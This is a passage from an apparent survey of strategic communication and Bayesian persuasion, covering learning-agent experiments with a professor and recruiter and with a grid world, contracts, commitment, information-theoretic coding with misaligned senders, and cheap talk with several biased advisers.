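The sender's reward falls as p rises, so it offers p_min, or 0 if p_min is negative. In the letter example, V_RR is 1/3, V_RS is −1/3 and U₀ is 0, so p_min is 1/2. Both kinds of advice recommend hiring a strong student, so an equal mix recommends every strong student and half of the weak ones.

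In the letter experiment, Sreenivas and Larson used bandit algorithms, which try options repeatedly and learn how much reward each one gives. The professor program chose p₁ from 0, 0.5 and 1, and p₂ in steps of 0.05, and kept its choice for 50 letters at a time. The recruiter program received both numbers and the recommendation before deciding whether to hire. Each of the 100 runs had 200,000 letters.

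The professor program settled on two policies. One recommended every strong student and 45% of the weak ones. The other recommended no strong students and 55% of the weak ones, and the recruiter program learned to hire the students without a recommendation. The two policies give the recruiter the same information with the meaning of a recommendation reversed, since the unrecommended group under the second contains every strong student and 45% of the weak ones.

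On average the professor earned 0.54 and the recruiter 0.06, compared with 0.67 and 0 in theory. The professor likely stopped at 45% because, at exactly one half, hiring a recommended student gives the recruiter an average payoff of zero, so a learner has no reason to prefer it. The theory assumes that the receiver settles ties in the sender's favour. To avoid relying on that assumption, Dughmi has the professor recommend just under half of the weak students. If the recruiter always followed the recommendations, the 45% policy would earn the professor 0.63 and the recruiter 0.03. The programs' continued experimenting probably accounts for the rest of the gap. When Sreenivas and Larson let p₂ vary in steps of 0.02, the professor had more policies to explore and its average fell to 0.45.

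### Apples and diamonds

The second environment is a 10-by-10 grid containing one apple and one diamond. When the receiver collects either object, a new one appears elsewhere. The receiver earns 1 per apple and nothing for diamonds. The sender sees the whole grid but can only recommend moves. It earns cos θ for each apple the receiver collects and sin θ for each diamond, where θ is the angle between the two agents' reward vectors. At 0° they want the same thing, at 90° the sender cares only about diamonds, and at 180° it loses 1 per apple.

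Sreenivas and Larson also varied how far the receiver could see. It saw about 10% of the grid on average with low visibility and about 50% with high visibility. Without advice, it walked towards the nearest apple in view, or at random if it saw none. It scored −20.8 this way with low visibility and 11.7 with high visibility. Scores with advice are about 21 points below the number of apples collected, presumably because moving lowers the score. The table gives the average scores when advice was free.

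| Angle | Receiver, low visibility | Sender, low visibility | Receiver, high visibility | Sender, high visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| 30° | 45.2 | 50.3 | 48.6 | 43.1 |
| 45° | 33.2 | 49.5 | 46.6 | 32.2 |
| 60° | 11.0 | 49.4 | 43.3 | 18.2 |
| 90° | −6.3 | 47.7 | 35.3 | −3.4 |
| 180° | −6.2 | −35.4 | 31.8 | −74.8 |

With low visibility, the sender usually chose p = 0 and recommended only what suited itself. The formula for p_min explains why it could. A receiver that scores −20.8 alone does better by following even a sender that wants only diamonds, because it picks up some apples on the way. With high visibility and angles below 90°, the sender chose a higher p, but the increase shrank as the angle grew. At 60°, higher visibility raised the receiver's score from 11.0 to 43.3 and lowered the sender's by about 31 points.

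Unlike the recruiter, this receiver kept much of the gain from advice. At 90° and high visibility it scored 35.3, about 24 points more than it scored alone. The formula assumes that a receiver follows all the advice or none of it, but this one could learn to rely on its own observations when it saw an apple and follow the sender when it didn't. It gained even from a directly opposed sender, but the model requires the sender to recommend something at every step, and an opposed sender would probably rather stay silent.

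### What the recruiter could find out for herself

The recruiter can use the same defence. Suppose she can interview each student after reading the letter, and her impression is right 65% of the time. The interview is worthless by itself, because a good impression raises the chance that a student is strong from 33% to only 48%, and she would still hire nobody.

Combined with a letter, it changes what the professor can get away with. If he went on recommending half of the weak students, she would hire only the recommended students who interviewed well, and his payoff would fall from 0.67 to 0.33. He does better with a letter convincing enough to outweigh a bad interview, which requires

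0.35 × 1/3 ≥ 0.65 × 2p₂/3.

The professor can then recommend at most 27% of the weak students. His payoff is 0.51 and hers is 0.15. She hires everyone he recommends, so the interviews never change a decision. She gains only because he knows she could hold them. If interviews cost her a little, he can be slightly less honest, because she will skip any that aren't worth the cost.

### Paying for honesty

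A contract can also give the sender a stake in the receiver's success. Sreenivas and Larson let the sender propose a linear contract, which states p and the fraction c of the receiver's reward that the sender will collect. The receiver can accept, or refuse and act without advice.

Write V_SS for the sender's own reward when the receiver follows sender-optimal advice, and V_SR for its reward when the receiver follows receiver-optimal advice. Moving from fully selfish to fully honest advice costs the sender V_SS − V_SR and brings it c(V_RR − V_RS) in extra payments. Honesty therefore pays the sender only if c is above

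ĉ = (V_SS − V_SR)/(V_RR − V_RS).

Since c can't exceed 1, a contract can make the sender prefer honesty only when the receiver gains more from honesty than the sender loses. In the letter example, both amounts are 2/3, because every weak hire lowers the recruiter's payoff by exactly as much as it raises the professor's. So ĉ is 1, and no contract that leaves the recruiter any of her payoff makes the professor prefer an honest letter. In the bandit experiment, contracts raised the professor's average only from 0.54 to 0.55 and lowered the recruiter's from 0.06 to 0.02.

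Honesty was cheaper in the grid world, where the sender often learned to sell it. The scores below are after payment.

| Angle | Receiver, low visibility | Sender, low visibility | Receiver, high visibility | Sender, high visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6.3 | 78.5 | 20.1 | 81.0 |
| 30° | 3.4 | 83.1 | 17.5 | 70.5 |
| 45° | 5.5 | 69.3 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| 60° | 3.8 | 50.5 | 23.6 | 34.0 |
| 90° | −3.4 | 34.8 | 20.2 | 6.5 |
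| 180° | −8.4 | −33.9 | 11.3 | −55.0 |

At 60° and low visibility, contracts raised the number of apples from 31 to 46 and halved the number of diamonds. The advice served the receiver better, but the sender took so much of the proceeds that the receiver's score fell from 11.0 to 3.8. Contracts lowered the receiver's score in every setting except 90° with low visibility, where it rose slightly and the sender's score fell from 47.7 to 34.8. The sender could have kept giving free advice, so it had evidently not learned its best policy.

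When interests were fairly close, the sender took at least 80% of the receiver's reward with low visibility and typically 60% with high visibility. The difference depends on how well the receiver can do without advice. With identical interests, the receiver earns about 53.7 with full advice. If the sender takes 60%, the receiver keeps 21.5, which is more than the 11.7 it can earn alone with high visibility. If the sender takes 80%, the receiver keeps only 10.7 and should refuse. The sender's share could change only in steps of 20 percentage points, so 60% was the most it could take. With low visibility, the receiver scores −20.8 alone, so it should accept advice even if it keeps only a tiny share of the reward.

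The combined score was also lower with contracts than without in all 12 settings, though some of the differences are small. The largest drop, from 107.4 to 84.8, came at 0° with low visibility, where there was no conflict to resolve. The receiver collected fewer apples there, probably because it turned down some of the sender's offers.

In a further test, Sreenivas and Larson gave the receiver a more systematic search method, which raised its solo scores to −11.1 and 22.3. The stronger receiver refused exploitative offers more often. At 0° and low visibility, it kept 24.9 under contracts instead of 6.3, while the sender's score fell from 78.5 to 59.9.

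### When the sender can break his word

All these results assume that the sender follows the rule he announced. But once the professor knows that a student is weak, he still prefers to recommend the student. If nothing stops him, he recommends everyone. A recruiter who expects this ignores his letters and hires no one, so the professor earns 0 instead of 2/3. A recruiter who believes the announced policy hires everyone and loses 1/3 per student on average.

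Partial commitment can be enough. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) assume that the sender follows his announced rule only with some probability and otherwise sends whatever message he likes. The receiver can't tell whether he followed the rule. Suppose the professor keeps to his policy 75% of the time and recommends everyone the rest of the time. To recommend half of the weak students overall, he must announce that he recommends only a third of them. At 50% reliability he must announce complete honesty, and below that no announcement persuades the receiver. His payoff is therefore 2/3 when his reliability is at least 50%, and 0 when it is lower.

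The recruiter gains nothing from the professor's unreliability, but other receivers can. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a political leader commissions a central bank report to persuade a firm to invest, and the firm chooses between a large investment, a small one and none. If the bank is fully independent, the report is worth nothing to the firm, whose expected profit stays at 0.25. If the bank resists the leader's pressure only two thirds of the time, the leader has to commission a fully revealing report to win a large investment, and the firm's expected profit rises to 0.33. If the bank is any less independent, even a fully revealing report can't win a large investment.

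Receivers often can't see how a sender chooses his messages but can see how often he sends each one. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, ask which policies a sender will keep to if he can cheat as long as those proportions stay the same. The professor will keep to his, because swapping a strong student for a weak one doesn't change the number of hires. So if a recruiter can see that the professor recommends two thirds of his students, the professor has no motive to cheat. He has no motive to be careful either, so this protection seems weak if telling students apart takes effort.

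Lin and Liu give the example of a used-car dealer who would cheat on his announced policy. 30% of his cars are good, and buyers want a car only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. His best policy under full commitment is to pass all the good cars and 3/7 of the bad ones, so that 60% pass. But only the good cars are worth anything to him unsold. If buyers can see only that 60% of cars pass, he gains by failing all the good cars and passing the same number of additional bad ones. Buyers foresee this, so no car is sold under any policy he would stick to.

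*Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) tries to limit the sender's temptation to deviate by considering only policies that never require him to send a message he likes less than saying nothing. The professor's policy already qualifies, because the recruiter rejects a student whether the professor sends a letter without a recommendation or no letter at all. But the professor would still prefer to recommend that student, so the recruiter needs some further check on him.

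A public record of past accuracy can supply the needed commitment. According to *Persuasion for the long run*, a sender who faces a series of one-time receivers can sustain the full-commitment outcome without loss if the record contains only coarse summary statistics. A complete record often works less well, because keeping the sender honest requires carrying out wasteful punishments. For automated senders, Dughmi suggests publishing the policy's source code and letting receivers check it with audits or statistical tests.

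Verifiable evidence can also replace a promise, even if the sender can hide some of it. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) models a sender who privately runs tests and discloses only the results he likes. He can't forge a result, but the receiver doesn't know how many tests he ran. If he can always run at least one test and cares only about the receiver's action, he can do as well as he would under full commitment. Suppose the professor can give each student either one test or two, with equal probability, and shows the recruiter a pass whenever he has one. If strong students always pass, the test must pass only 38% of weak students at each attempt, so that half of them have a pass to show. The recruiter discounts a pass because he may have hidden a fail, and the letter is again worth nothing to her.

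## Coding when the sender has its own objective

The professor's letter reached the recruiter exactly as he wrote it. Engineers usually face the opposite problem, where both sides want the message understood but the channel garbles it. In Shannon's theory, an encoder turns data into signals, a noisy channel alters some of them, and a decoder reconstructs the data. One designer chooses the encoder and decoder together to serve a single aim.

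A channel's capacity C is the highest possible mutual information between its input and output, in bits per use. A binary line that flips 10% of its bits has a capacity of 0.53 bits, and one that flips 32% has a capacity of 0.10 bits. A cooperating sender and receiver can communicate almost without error at any rate below C by coding over long blocks of data. If describing the data exactly takes more bits than that, they have to accept some distortion, which is a measure of error such as the share of wrong symbols or the average squared error. The rate-distortion function gives the fewest bits per symbol that keep the average distortion below a chosen level, assuming both sides measure error the same way. A sender who measures it differently uses the bits to convey what matters to him, and the receiver interprets them in her own interest.

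### A persuader on a noisy line

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Strategic Communication* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2018) studies a committed sender, like Kamenica and Gentzkow's, who communicates over a noisy channel. He observes a long sequence of independent states and encodes the whole sequence using a rule he has announced to the receiver. She sees the noisy output and may also have side information, such as a test result for each state. She then takes one action per state to maximise her own average payoff, and if she is indifferent, she does what is worse for him.

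Their main theorem reduces this to a problem about a single state U. The sender chooses how a message W depends on U, and the receiver sees W and her side information Z before she acts. As the sequence grows, his best average payoff approaches the most he can get in this small problem, provided that

I(U; W | Z) ≤ C.

The left side is the number of bits the message adds for a receiver who already has Z.

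The professor's best letter needs 0.25 bits per student. If the line carries 1 bit per student, he leaves three quarters of it unused, because any further information would help the recruiter pick out the weak students he recommended. Increasing the line's capacity beyond 0.25 bits per student therefore doesn't help her.

If the line carries only 0.1 bits per student, the professor must send a less informative letter. At best, he recommends 77% of the strong students and 39% of the weak ones, and she hires 52% of all students instead of 67%. The letter is still worth nothing to her, so the noise hurts only the professor. He also needs long blocks to get close to 52%. If he sent a single digit per student over the line that flips 32% of digits, he could get at most 46% hired.

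When a sender codes over blocks, a receiver with her own aims will exploit any information the code reveals by accident. Le Treust and Tomala prove that a standard method, which Wyner and Ziv devised for receivers with side information, reveals almost no extra information. For nearly every state in the block, the receiver's belief ends up close to the one the sender intended.

Side information, meaning what the receiver learns about the state from other sources, affects the sender in two opposite ways. He needn't send what she can work out herself, which saves bits when the channel's capacity is low. But it also lets her make some decisions against his wishes. In Le Treust and Tomala's example, two states are equally likely, and the sender always wants the action that the receiver takes only if she is more than 60% sure of the second state. Over a noiseless channel, she takes that action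 83% of the time. If she also has a test that is positive in 90% of cases in the second state and 30% of cases in the first, she takes it 64% of the time over a noiseless channel and 63% over a channel with a capacity of 0.1 bits.

With only the test, she would take his favoured action 60% of the time. His messages on the clean line raise that by about four percentage points, but they don't increase her expected payoff, because after either message she could do equally well by following the test alone. The test itself raises her expected payoff from 6.5 to 7.85.

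*Strategic Communication with Side Information at the Decoder* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2019) restates the problem with separate distortion functions for the sender and receiver. If the functions are equal, the classical solution for a cooperating pair applies. Otherwise, the sender designs his code to control the receiver's beliefs, and she may learn less than the channel could have conveyed.

### What the sender spends his bits on

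When the state has several parts and the line is limited, the sender must also choose which parts to convey. *Semantic Rate Distortion and Posterior Design* (Akyol, 2026) solves this problem for normally distributed (Gaussian) states. The receiver estimates the state X as well as she can. The sender commits to his code and wants her estimate to be close to BX + V, where B is a fixed transformation and V is random noise independent of X.

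Take a single number X with a variance of 1, and let B be a number β. If K is the variance of the receiver's remaining error, the sender's expected squared loss is a constant plus

(2β − 1)K.

The sender wants K as small as possible and uses every bit if β is above ½, but prefers to say nothing if β is below ½. The lobbyist who commissions a study faces the same threshold. With R bits, K can't fall below 4⁻ᴿ, so each extra bit divides the error variance by at most four.

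When a state has several parts, the number of bits limits the product of the error variances along independent directions, and the sender chooses how to divide the bits. Suppose a seller knows a car's comfort and its running costs, which are independent and each have a variance of 1. He wants the buyer's estimates to be 0.9 times the true comfort and 0.3 times the true running costs. With one bit per car, he uses the whole bit on comfort, which leaves her with error variances of ¼ and 1, a total of 1.25. A seller who shared her aims would split the bit evenly and leave ½ on each, a total of 1. However many more bits the first seller had, he would use them all on comfort, so her total error would stay above 1.

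Akyol also interprets the limited attention, context and computation of language models as limits on a rate of this kind, and concludes from this that accuracy improves as models grow. That interpretation rests on an analogy, and the theorem for Gaussian states doesn't depend on it.

### An honest choice of topic

*Attention to Entropic Communication* (Enßlin, Weidinger and Frank, 2024) studies a receiver who infers nothing from the sender's choice of topic. Each message consists of a topic, which is some function of the state, and data, which is the sender's expected value for that function. An honest sender has to report the data truthfully but can pick the topic. The receiver trusts him and applies the maximum entropy principle, which means she adopts the belief that agrees with the message and is closest to what she believed before.

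In this model, a liar needs to know only his listener's payoff function, because he can assert whatever would make his preferred action look best to her. An honest manipulator can use only true statements, so he also has to know her existing beliefs to predict how each statement will change them.

Enßlin and colleagues illustrate topic choice in two dimensions. The receiver's beliefs centre on the point (0, 0), and the sender's more precise beliefs centre on (1, 0). The receiver wants her action to match the state, while the sender wants it to match the state rotated by an angle φ. He chooses a topic that leads her to a compromise between the two.

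We can work out a simple version of this by hand. A hiker is looking for a spring, and a guide knows it is 1 km east of her. He would rather she ended up at his cousin's café, which is also 1 km away but 60° north of east. He may report only one number, the spring's position along a compass line of his choice. She moves her belief about the spring's location that far along the line and walks there. Whichever line he picks, she ends up on the circle whose diameter runs from her starting point to the spring. The point on that circle nearest the café is north-east of her, so the guide reports the spring's position along the north-east line.

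He tells her truthfully that the spring's position along this line is 0.71 km, and she walks to a point 0.5 km east and 0.5 km north. The table gives the squared distances for other angles, in square kilometres. If he said nothing, she would stay where she was and both distances would be 1.

| Angle between spring and café | Angle between spring and reported line | Hiker to spring | Hiker to café | Hiker to café if he revealed the exact spot |
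|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 27° | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 60° | 45° | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 90° | 58° | 0.72 | 0.38 | 2.00 |
| 120° | 70° | 0.88 | 0.68 | 3.00 |
| 180° | 90° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The receiver gets closer to the spring at every angle except 180°, even though she trusts the sender completely. At 180°, he truthfully reports how far north the spring is. The distance is zero, so his report gives her no reason to move.

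The hiker's mistake is to ignore the sender's choice of line, which is evidence. If she knew that his café was always 60° anticlockwise of the spring, she could work out that the spring was 45° clockwise of whatever line he mentioned, and find it exactly. He would then have a reason to change which line he mentioned, and they would be playing Crawford and Sobel's game again.

A well-meaning sender with a limited channel also has to leave things out. Enßlin and colleagues show that if he knows only how sharply the receiver's payoff falls when she gets each state slightly wrong, he should aim to convey what they call attention, which is his probability for each state multiplied by that sharpness and rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose a forecaster thinks a river will be either 1 m below or 1 m above its normal level, with equal probability, and he can send only one bell curve. If both cases matter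 equally to the receiver, he sends a wide curve centred on 0. If only floods matter to her, he sends a narrow curve centred on 1 m, which serves her well even though it omits the equally likely low level.

The rescaling keeps the forecaster's message accurate. An older formula, weighted relative entropy, puts the importance weights directly into the measure of lost information. If the weights rise steeply enough with the water level, a forecaster who minimises this measure can announce a level of 3 m that he thinks very unlikely. He does so only because he is using a bad measure of what the receiver needs, though a reader could mistake this for misaligned interests.

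### A receiver who announces how she will read

In *Achievable Rates for Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, Vora and Kulkarni (2023) study a noiseless channel in which the receiver moves first by announcing a decoding rule, which fixes what she will conclude from each message. The sender then picks the message whose decoding suits him best. If several suit him equally, Vora and Kulkarni assume that he picks the one that is worst for her.

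Suppose a professor reports on a class of 100 students to a recruiter, who knows that on average 10% of students are strong. The professor gains 1 for each weak student the recruiter records as strong and loses 2 for each strong student she records as weak. If she believes whatever he writes, he calls all 100 students strong.

She does much better by announcing that she will accept only lists of exactly ten names and replace any other list with an arbitrary list of ten. If the class has ten strong students, he can now add a weak one only by dropping a strong one, which gains him 1 but loses him 2, so he names the ten strong students. This is selective decoding, in which the receiver reads a chosen subset of messages correctly and deliberately misreads the rest. It works as a filter because the sender can't gain by lying with any message the receiver will accept.

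The rule causes some errors when the class doesn't have exactly ten strong students. In a class of 100, the number typically differs from ten by about three, so about 3% of the entries are wrong. Among 10,000 students, about 0.3% are wrong, and the share approaches zero as the block grows. But Vora and Kulkarni prove that if any lie leaves the sender at least as well off as the truth, no rule can make the chance of at least one wrong entry approach zero as the block grows.

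For two symbols, reliable recovery in this approximate sense is possible if and only if

u(weak recorded as strong) + u(strong recorded as weak) < 0,

where u is the sender's payoff relative to the truth. Here the sum is 1 − 2 = −1. If the sum is zero or more, the probability that she recovers the list even approximately goes to zero in long blocks, whatever rule she announces. The professor from the recommendation letter gains 1 from each weak student hired and loses 1 for each strong student passed over, so his sum is exactly zero. He doesn't mind which ten names he puts on the list, and in the worst case they tell her nothing.

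With more than two symbols, every cycle of swaps has to leave the sender worse off overall. In one of Vora and Kulkarni's examples with three symbols, the sender gains 1 from three of the six possible lies and loses 4 from each of the others. The receiver can still recover nearly everything, because any set of lies that keeps the symbols in their expected proportions includes at least one of the lies that lose the sender 4. Vora and Kulkarni don't yet know whether recovery is possible when the sender's best swaps give him no net gain or loss.

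### Why a clean line still has a maximum rate

Under the quota, the recruiter uses only part of the line's capacity. About 2^(0.47n) lists label 10% of n students as strong, so the messages she accepts carry 0.47 bits per student, while the line could carry 1 bit. Accepting more messages would give the professor more ways to lie, though it would do no harm if the two were cooperating.

Suppose she also accepts a list that calls 30 of the 100 students strong. If the class has ten strong students, the worst case for the professor is that the list omits all ten. He still gains 30 and loses 20, so he prefers this list to the truth for any such class, and accepting even one such list ruins her rule. The gain and the loss balance at 20 names, so she can't accept any list that calls more than 20% of the students strong. Only about 2^(0.72n) lists fall within that limit.

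In general, let p be the share of strong students, a the sender's gain from the profitable lie and b his loss from the costly one. Any reliable rate R then satisfies

H(p) ≤ R ≤ H(min{pb/a, ½}),

where H(q) is the entropy of two outcomes with probabilities q and 1 − q. With p = 0.1, a = 1 and b = 2, this runs from 0.47 to 0.72 bits. The true maximum may be lower. If the recruiter accepted every list of ten and every list of twenty, the professor would name the ten strong students and add ten weak ones, so 10% of the entries would be wrong.

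Vora and Kulkarni show the same harm numerically with p = 0.3 and the same gain and loss. The formula's upper limit is then 1 bit, which rules out nothing. They calculated results for blocks of up to ten symbols, with the receiver accepting one, two, three or four different counts of the first symbol. Accepting more counts raised the probability of a nearly correct reconstruction when the sender was cooperative but lowered it when the sender was strategic.

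If both kinds of lie make the sender worse off, he tells the truth under any sensible rule, and every rate from H(p) to 1 is achievable, as in Shannon's theory.

### Mismatch without a motive

Information theorists already used "mismatched" for a different problem, in which the receiver decodes with the wrong rule because nobody knows the channel exactly or because the best rule takes too much computation. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* (Scarlett, Guillén i Fàbregas and colleagues, 2020) surveys this work. The decoder is fixed, and the designer chooses the set of signals, or codebook, that works best with it. The highest reliable rate under that decoder is the mismatch capacity.

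Some mismatches of this kind do no harm. Suppose a line flips 10% of its digits and the decoder is built for a line that flips 20%. It still picks the codeword closest to what it received, as the best decoder would. But if it is built for a line that flips 90%, it picks the codeword furthest away. The designer knows about this fault and tries to work around it, whereas the professor looks for weaknesses in the recruiter's rule to exploit.

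A model by Lapidoth comes closer to the strategic case. The encoder has his own measure of error, and the receiver takes it into account when she chooses the codebook. The encoder then sends whichever entry is closest to the data by his own measure, without considering how the receiver will decode it. In contrast, Vora and Kulkarni's sender responds to the receiver's decoding rule. The two problems coincide if the receiver takes every accepted message literally, and Vora and Kulkarni use Lapidoth's result to prove that a rate of H(p) is achievable.

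### Long blocks, known payoffs and a binding promise

A quota is useless for a single decision and works poorly for a few. A class of ten has exactly one strong student only 39% of the time, and 35% of the time it has none, so the professor has to name a weak one. The theorems also assume that the states are independent and that both sides know how often each occurs. If one year's students are unusually good, the quota forces the professor to leave out some of the strong ones.

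The receiver also has to know the sender's payoffs, and near the threshold a small mistake about them does great harm. Suppose the recruiter thinks the professor loses 1.1 for each strong student she records as weak, when he really loses 0.9. She expects him to lose 0.1 on every swap, but he gains 0.1, so he will hand in a list of ten weak students that meets her quota perfectly. Le Treust and Tomala's sender likewise has to know exactly how sure the receiver must be before she acts.

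Finally, these results depend on one side keeping a promise. In the models by Akyol and by Le Treust and Tomala, the sender must stick to his announced code. In Vora and Kulkarni's, the receiver must stick to her decoding rule even when she would rather not. If the professor hands in thirteen names and the recruiter has good reason to think that all thirteen are strong, she still has to throw the list away. If she makes an exception, he will pad the next one. Software that applies a published rule could keep such a promise more easily than a recruiter who reads the lists herself.

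## A receiver with several biased advisers

In the budget example, the finance director could ask only the head of department. Now she can also ask his deputy, who wants more money too, or the company's cost controller, who wants to spend less. The value of a second adviser depends on what he wants and on whether he hears the head's answer before giving his own.

### Two opinions on one number

Suppose the head and the deputy both want £120,000 more than the department needs. They report separately, and the director grants the lower figure. If the head reports the exact need, the deputy gains nothing by exaggerating, because the director ignores the higher figure. Understating would only reduce the grant. The same is true for the head if the deputy reports the exact need, so honest reporting by both is an equilibrium.

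Honest reporting under this rule is fragile, as Battaglini (1999) points out in a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*. The two men could agree beforehand to add £120,000 each, and neither would want to break the agreement, since a lower figure would cut the budget and a higher one would change nothing. Honest mistakes also undermine the rule. If there is a small chance that one of them misread the accounts, the director can no longer conclude from two different figures that the higher one is a lie. His best estimate then lies between them, so a higher report raises the budget and the advisers again have a reason to exaggerate. Battaglini proves that when the state is a single number, no equilibrium in which both advisers report exactly what they saw survives even a tiny chance of error.

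Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, prove that no equilibrium fully reveals the state when advisers speak one after the other. Under the lower-figure rule, for example, the head can now ask for £120,000 too much, knowing that the deputy will willingly confirm it. If both advisers are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting one. With biases of 0.04 and 0.12, the director may as well listen only to the adviser whose bias is 0.04.

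If the advisers are biased in opposite directions, Krishna and Morgan find that consulting both always helps. This is probably because the controller gains by contesting an inflated request, while the deputy gains by leaving it unchallenged. If the debate continues and the advisers can rebut each other, the director can even learn the exact need.

Opposed advisers who report at the same time can also reveal everything, provided that their biases add up to no more than half the length of the scale. But the director has to react strangely when they disagree. Suppose the head wants £120,000 too much and the controller £120,000 too little. If the head's figure is higher than the controller's, the director grants the full £1 million, or nothing if the controller's figure is above £760,000. If the head's figure is lower, she grants the average of the two. When the department needs £500,000, a head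 who claims £600,000 gets £1 million, which is £380,000 more than he wants, whereas the truth would have left him only £120,000 short. A controller who understates the need also causes a £1 million grant, far more than he wants. To act this way, the director must believe that a small disagreement proves the department needs £1 million. Battaglini presents equilibria of this kind as a theoretical possibility and doesn't claim that they are plausible.

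### Asking each adviser a different question

The receiver can learn more from her advisers when she has more than one decision to make. Suppose the director sets one budget for staff and another for equipment. The head of research wants £200,000 more for staff than she does but agrees with her about equipment, while the head of IT wants £200,000 more for equipment than she does but agrees with her about staff. She asks the head of research only about equipment and the head of IT only about staff. Neither man's answer can change the budget he wants to inflate, so both tell the truth.

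Battaglini (2002) shows that the number of dimensions in a decision makes a qualitative difference to what the receiver can learn. She can rely on advisers who disagree with her about a budget as a whole, as long as their biases don't lie along the same line, because she can then ask each adviser a question on which that adviser's interests match hers.

For example, suppose the right budgets are 6 for staff and 4 for equipment, in units of £100,000. The head of research now wants 2 more for staff and 1 more for equipment, and the head of IT wants 1 more for equipment. The head of research disagrees with the director about both budgets, but he doesn't want to trade one for the other at a rate of two units of equipment per unit of staff. A small trade at that rate gains him as much on staff as it loses him on equipment, and a large trade in either direction makes him worse off.

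The director therefore asks the head of research how much equipment the department needs, and asks the head of IT for the staff need plus half the equipment need. If both men answer honestly, they say 4 and 8, and she subtracts half of 4 from 8 to get 6 for staff. If the head of research changes his answer, he moves the budgets only along the trade he doesn't want. The table gives each man's loss, the sum of the squared gaps between the budgets and his wishes.

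| Answers | Staff | Equipment | Loss, head of research | Loss, head of IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Head of research says 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| Head of research says 3 | 6.5 | 3 | 6.25 | 4.25 |
| Head of IT says 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Head of IT says 7 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

Each man does worse by changing his own answer, however large the biases are. If the head of research wanted 20 more for staff and 10 more for equipment, he would lose 500 by telling the truth and 501.25 by saying 5. With a single adviser reporting a single number, a bias of a quarter of the scale was enough to end communication.

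Battaglini uses this result to explain a puzzle about the United States Congress. Earlier models implied that a legislature learns less from a committee the further the committee's preferences are from its own, yet many committees strongly favor particular interests. Committees with extreme views can still inform the chamber if policy has several dimensions. His opening example is the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act, in which environmentalists talked about health and the car industry talked about jobs. Under his construction, Congress would have relied on the environmentalists for information about jobs and on the car industry for information about health. Because each lobby talked about its own subject instead, a receiver who wants to use the construction probably has to ask the questions herself.

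The arrangement also avoids the two problems that broke the lower-figure rule. Any pair of answers describes a possible state, so the director never has to decide whom to blame for a contradiction, and a small chance of error does no harm. Collusion fails because each man would have to lie for the other's benefit. In the simpler example, where each wants 2 more for one budget, they could cut each man's loss from 4 to 2 by agreeing to overstate both needs by 1. But the head of IT could then cut his loss further, to 1, by telling the truth about staff, and the head of research has the same incentive to break the agreement.

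The director does have to know the direction of each bias. If she were wrong by 10° about a bias of size 2, that adviser would gain by shifting the budgets by about 0.35, or £35,000. With a bias of 20 he would shift them ten times as far, so the size of a bias matters again when she doesn't know its direction exactly.

### When the budget has a limit

Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, point out that Battaglini's construction also depends on the state being free to fall anywhere on an endless plane. Real budgets can't be negative and usually have a ceiling. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed sum between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education, and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Following Battaglini, the policymaker asks the left-wing analyst about the military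 and the right-wing analyst about education, and healthcare gets the rest.

Suppose the total is 10 and the right division is 3 for education, 6 for the military and 1 for healthcare. If the right-wing analyst reports 5 for education and the other analyst truthfully reports 6 for the military, their answers add up to 11. The policymaker knows that somebody has lied but not who, and she still has to choose a division. Unless that choice is bad for both analysts, one of them may gain by causing the contradiction.

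In this case, giving everything to healthcare is a suitable punishment. Neither analyst would prefer that to the right division, so both tell the truth however biased they are. If one analyst wanted more for education and the other wanted less, no division would work as a punishment for both. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that when biases are very large, the receiver can learn everything only if such a common punishment exists. When biases are small relative to the range of possible states, she can learn everything regardless of the direction of each bias.

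The punishment still depends on what she believes after a contradiction. If the reports add up to 10.1, she seems to have little reason to conclude that education and the military need nothing. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore also study equilibria in which nearly matching reports lead to nearly matching beliefs. For two-dimensional sets of states with a smooth boundary, such as a disc, full revelation in these equilibria requires both biases to point in exactly the same direction, however small they are. But under mild conditions, some information gets through however large the biases are, unless they point in exactly opposite directions.

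### An enemy with a good record

All these results assume that the receiver knows what her advisers want. If she doesn't, she may judge them by their past behavior. In Sobel (1985), *A Theory of Credibility*, a receiver is unsure of an adviser's motives, and the adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving her accurate and valuable information. The paper also describes when he benefits from exploiting that reputation.

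Suppose an adviser helps the receiver with four decisions, with stakes of 1, 1, 1 and 10. In each, she chooses between two equally likely options and gains the stake if she is right or loses it if she is wrong. The adviser is either a friend, who gets the same payoff as she does, or an enemy, who gets the opposite. She thinks there is a 90% chance that he is a friend. If she catches him in a lie, she ignores him from then on, and both of them get 0 on average from the remaining decisions.

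An enemy who lies at once gains 1. If he tells the truth three times and then lies, he loses 3 and gains 10, so he ends up with 7. He therefore behaves like a friend until the last decision. Even if the receiver realizes this, she should follow the adviser every time, because she gains 3 from the first three answers and can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 from the last. But the three true answers give her no reason to raise her 90% estimate that he is a friend, since an enemy would have given them too. If the last decision were worth less than 4, an enemy would lie at once.

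A lie is harder to identify if honest advisers also make mistakes. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's theory to insiders and market gurus whose private information is imperfect. They find that an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever becoming certain that he is dishonest. Suppose an honest guru is wrong 20% of the time and a dishonest one 50% of the time. An investor who is 90% sure that a guru is honest should still be 78% sure after one wrong forecast, and a correct forecast would then raise that to 85%.

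### An honest adviser who has to look unbiased

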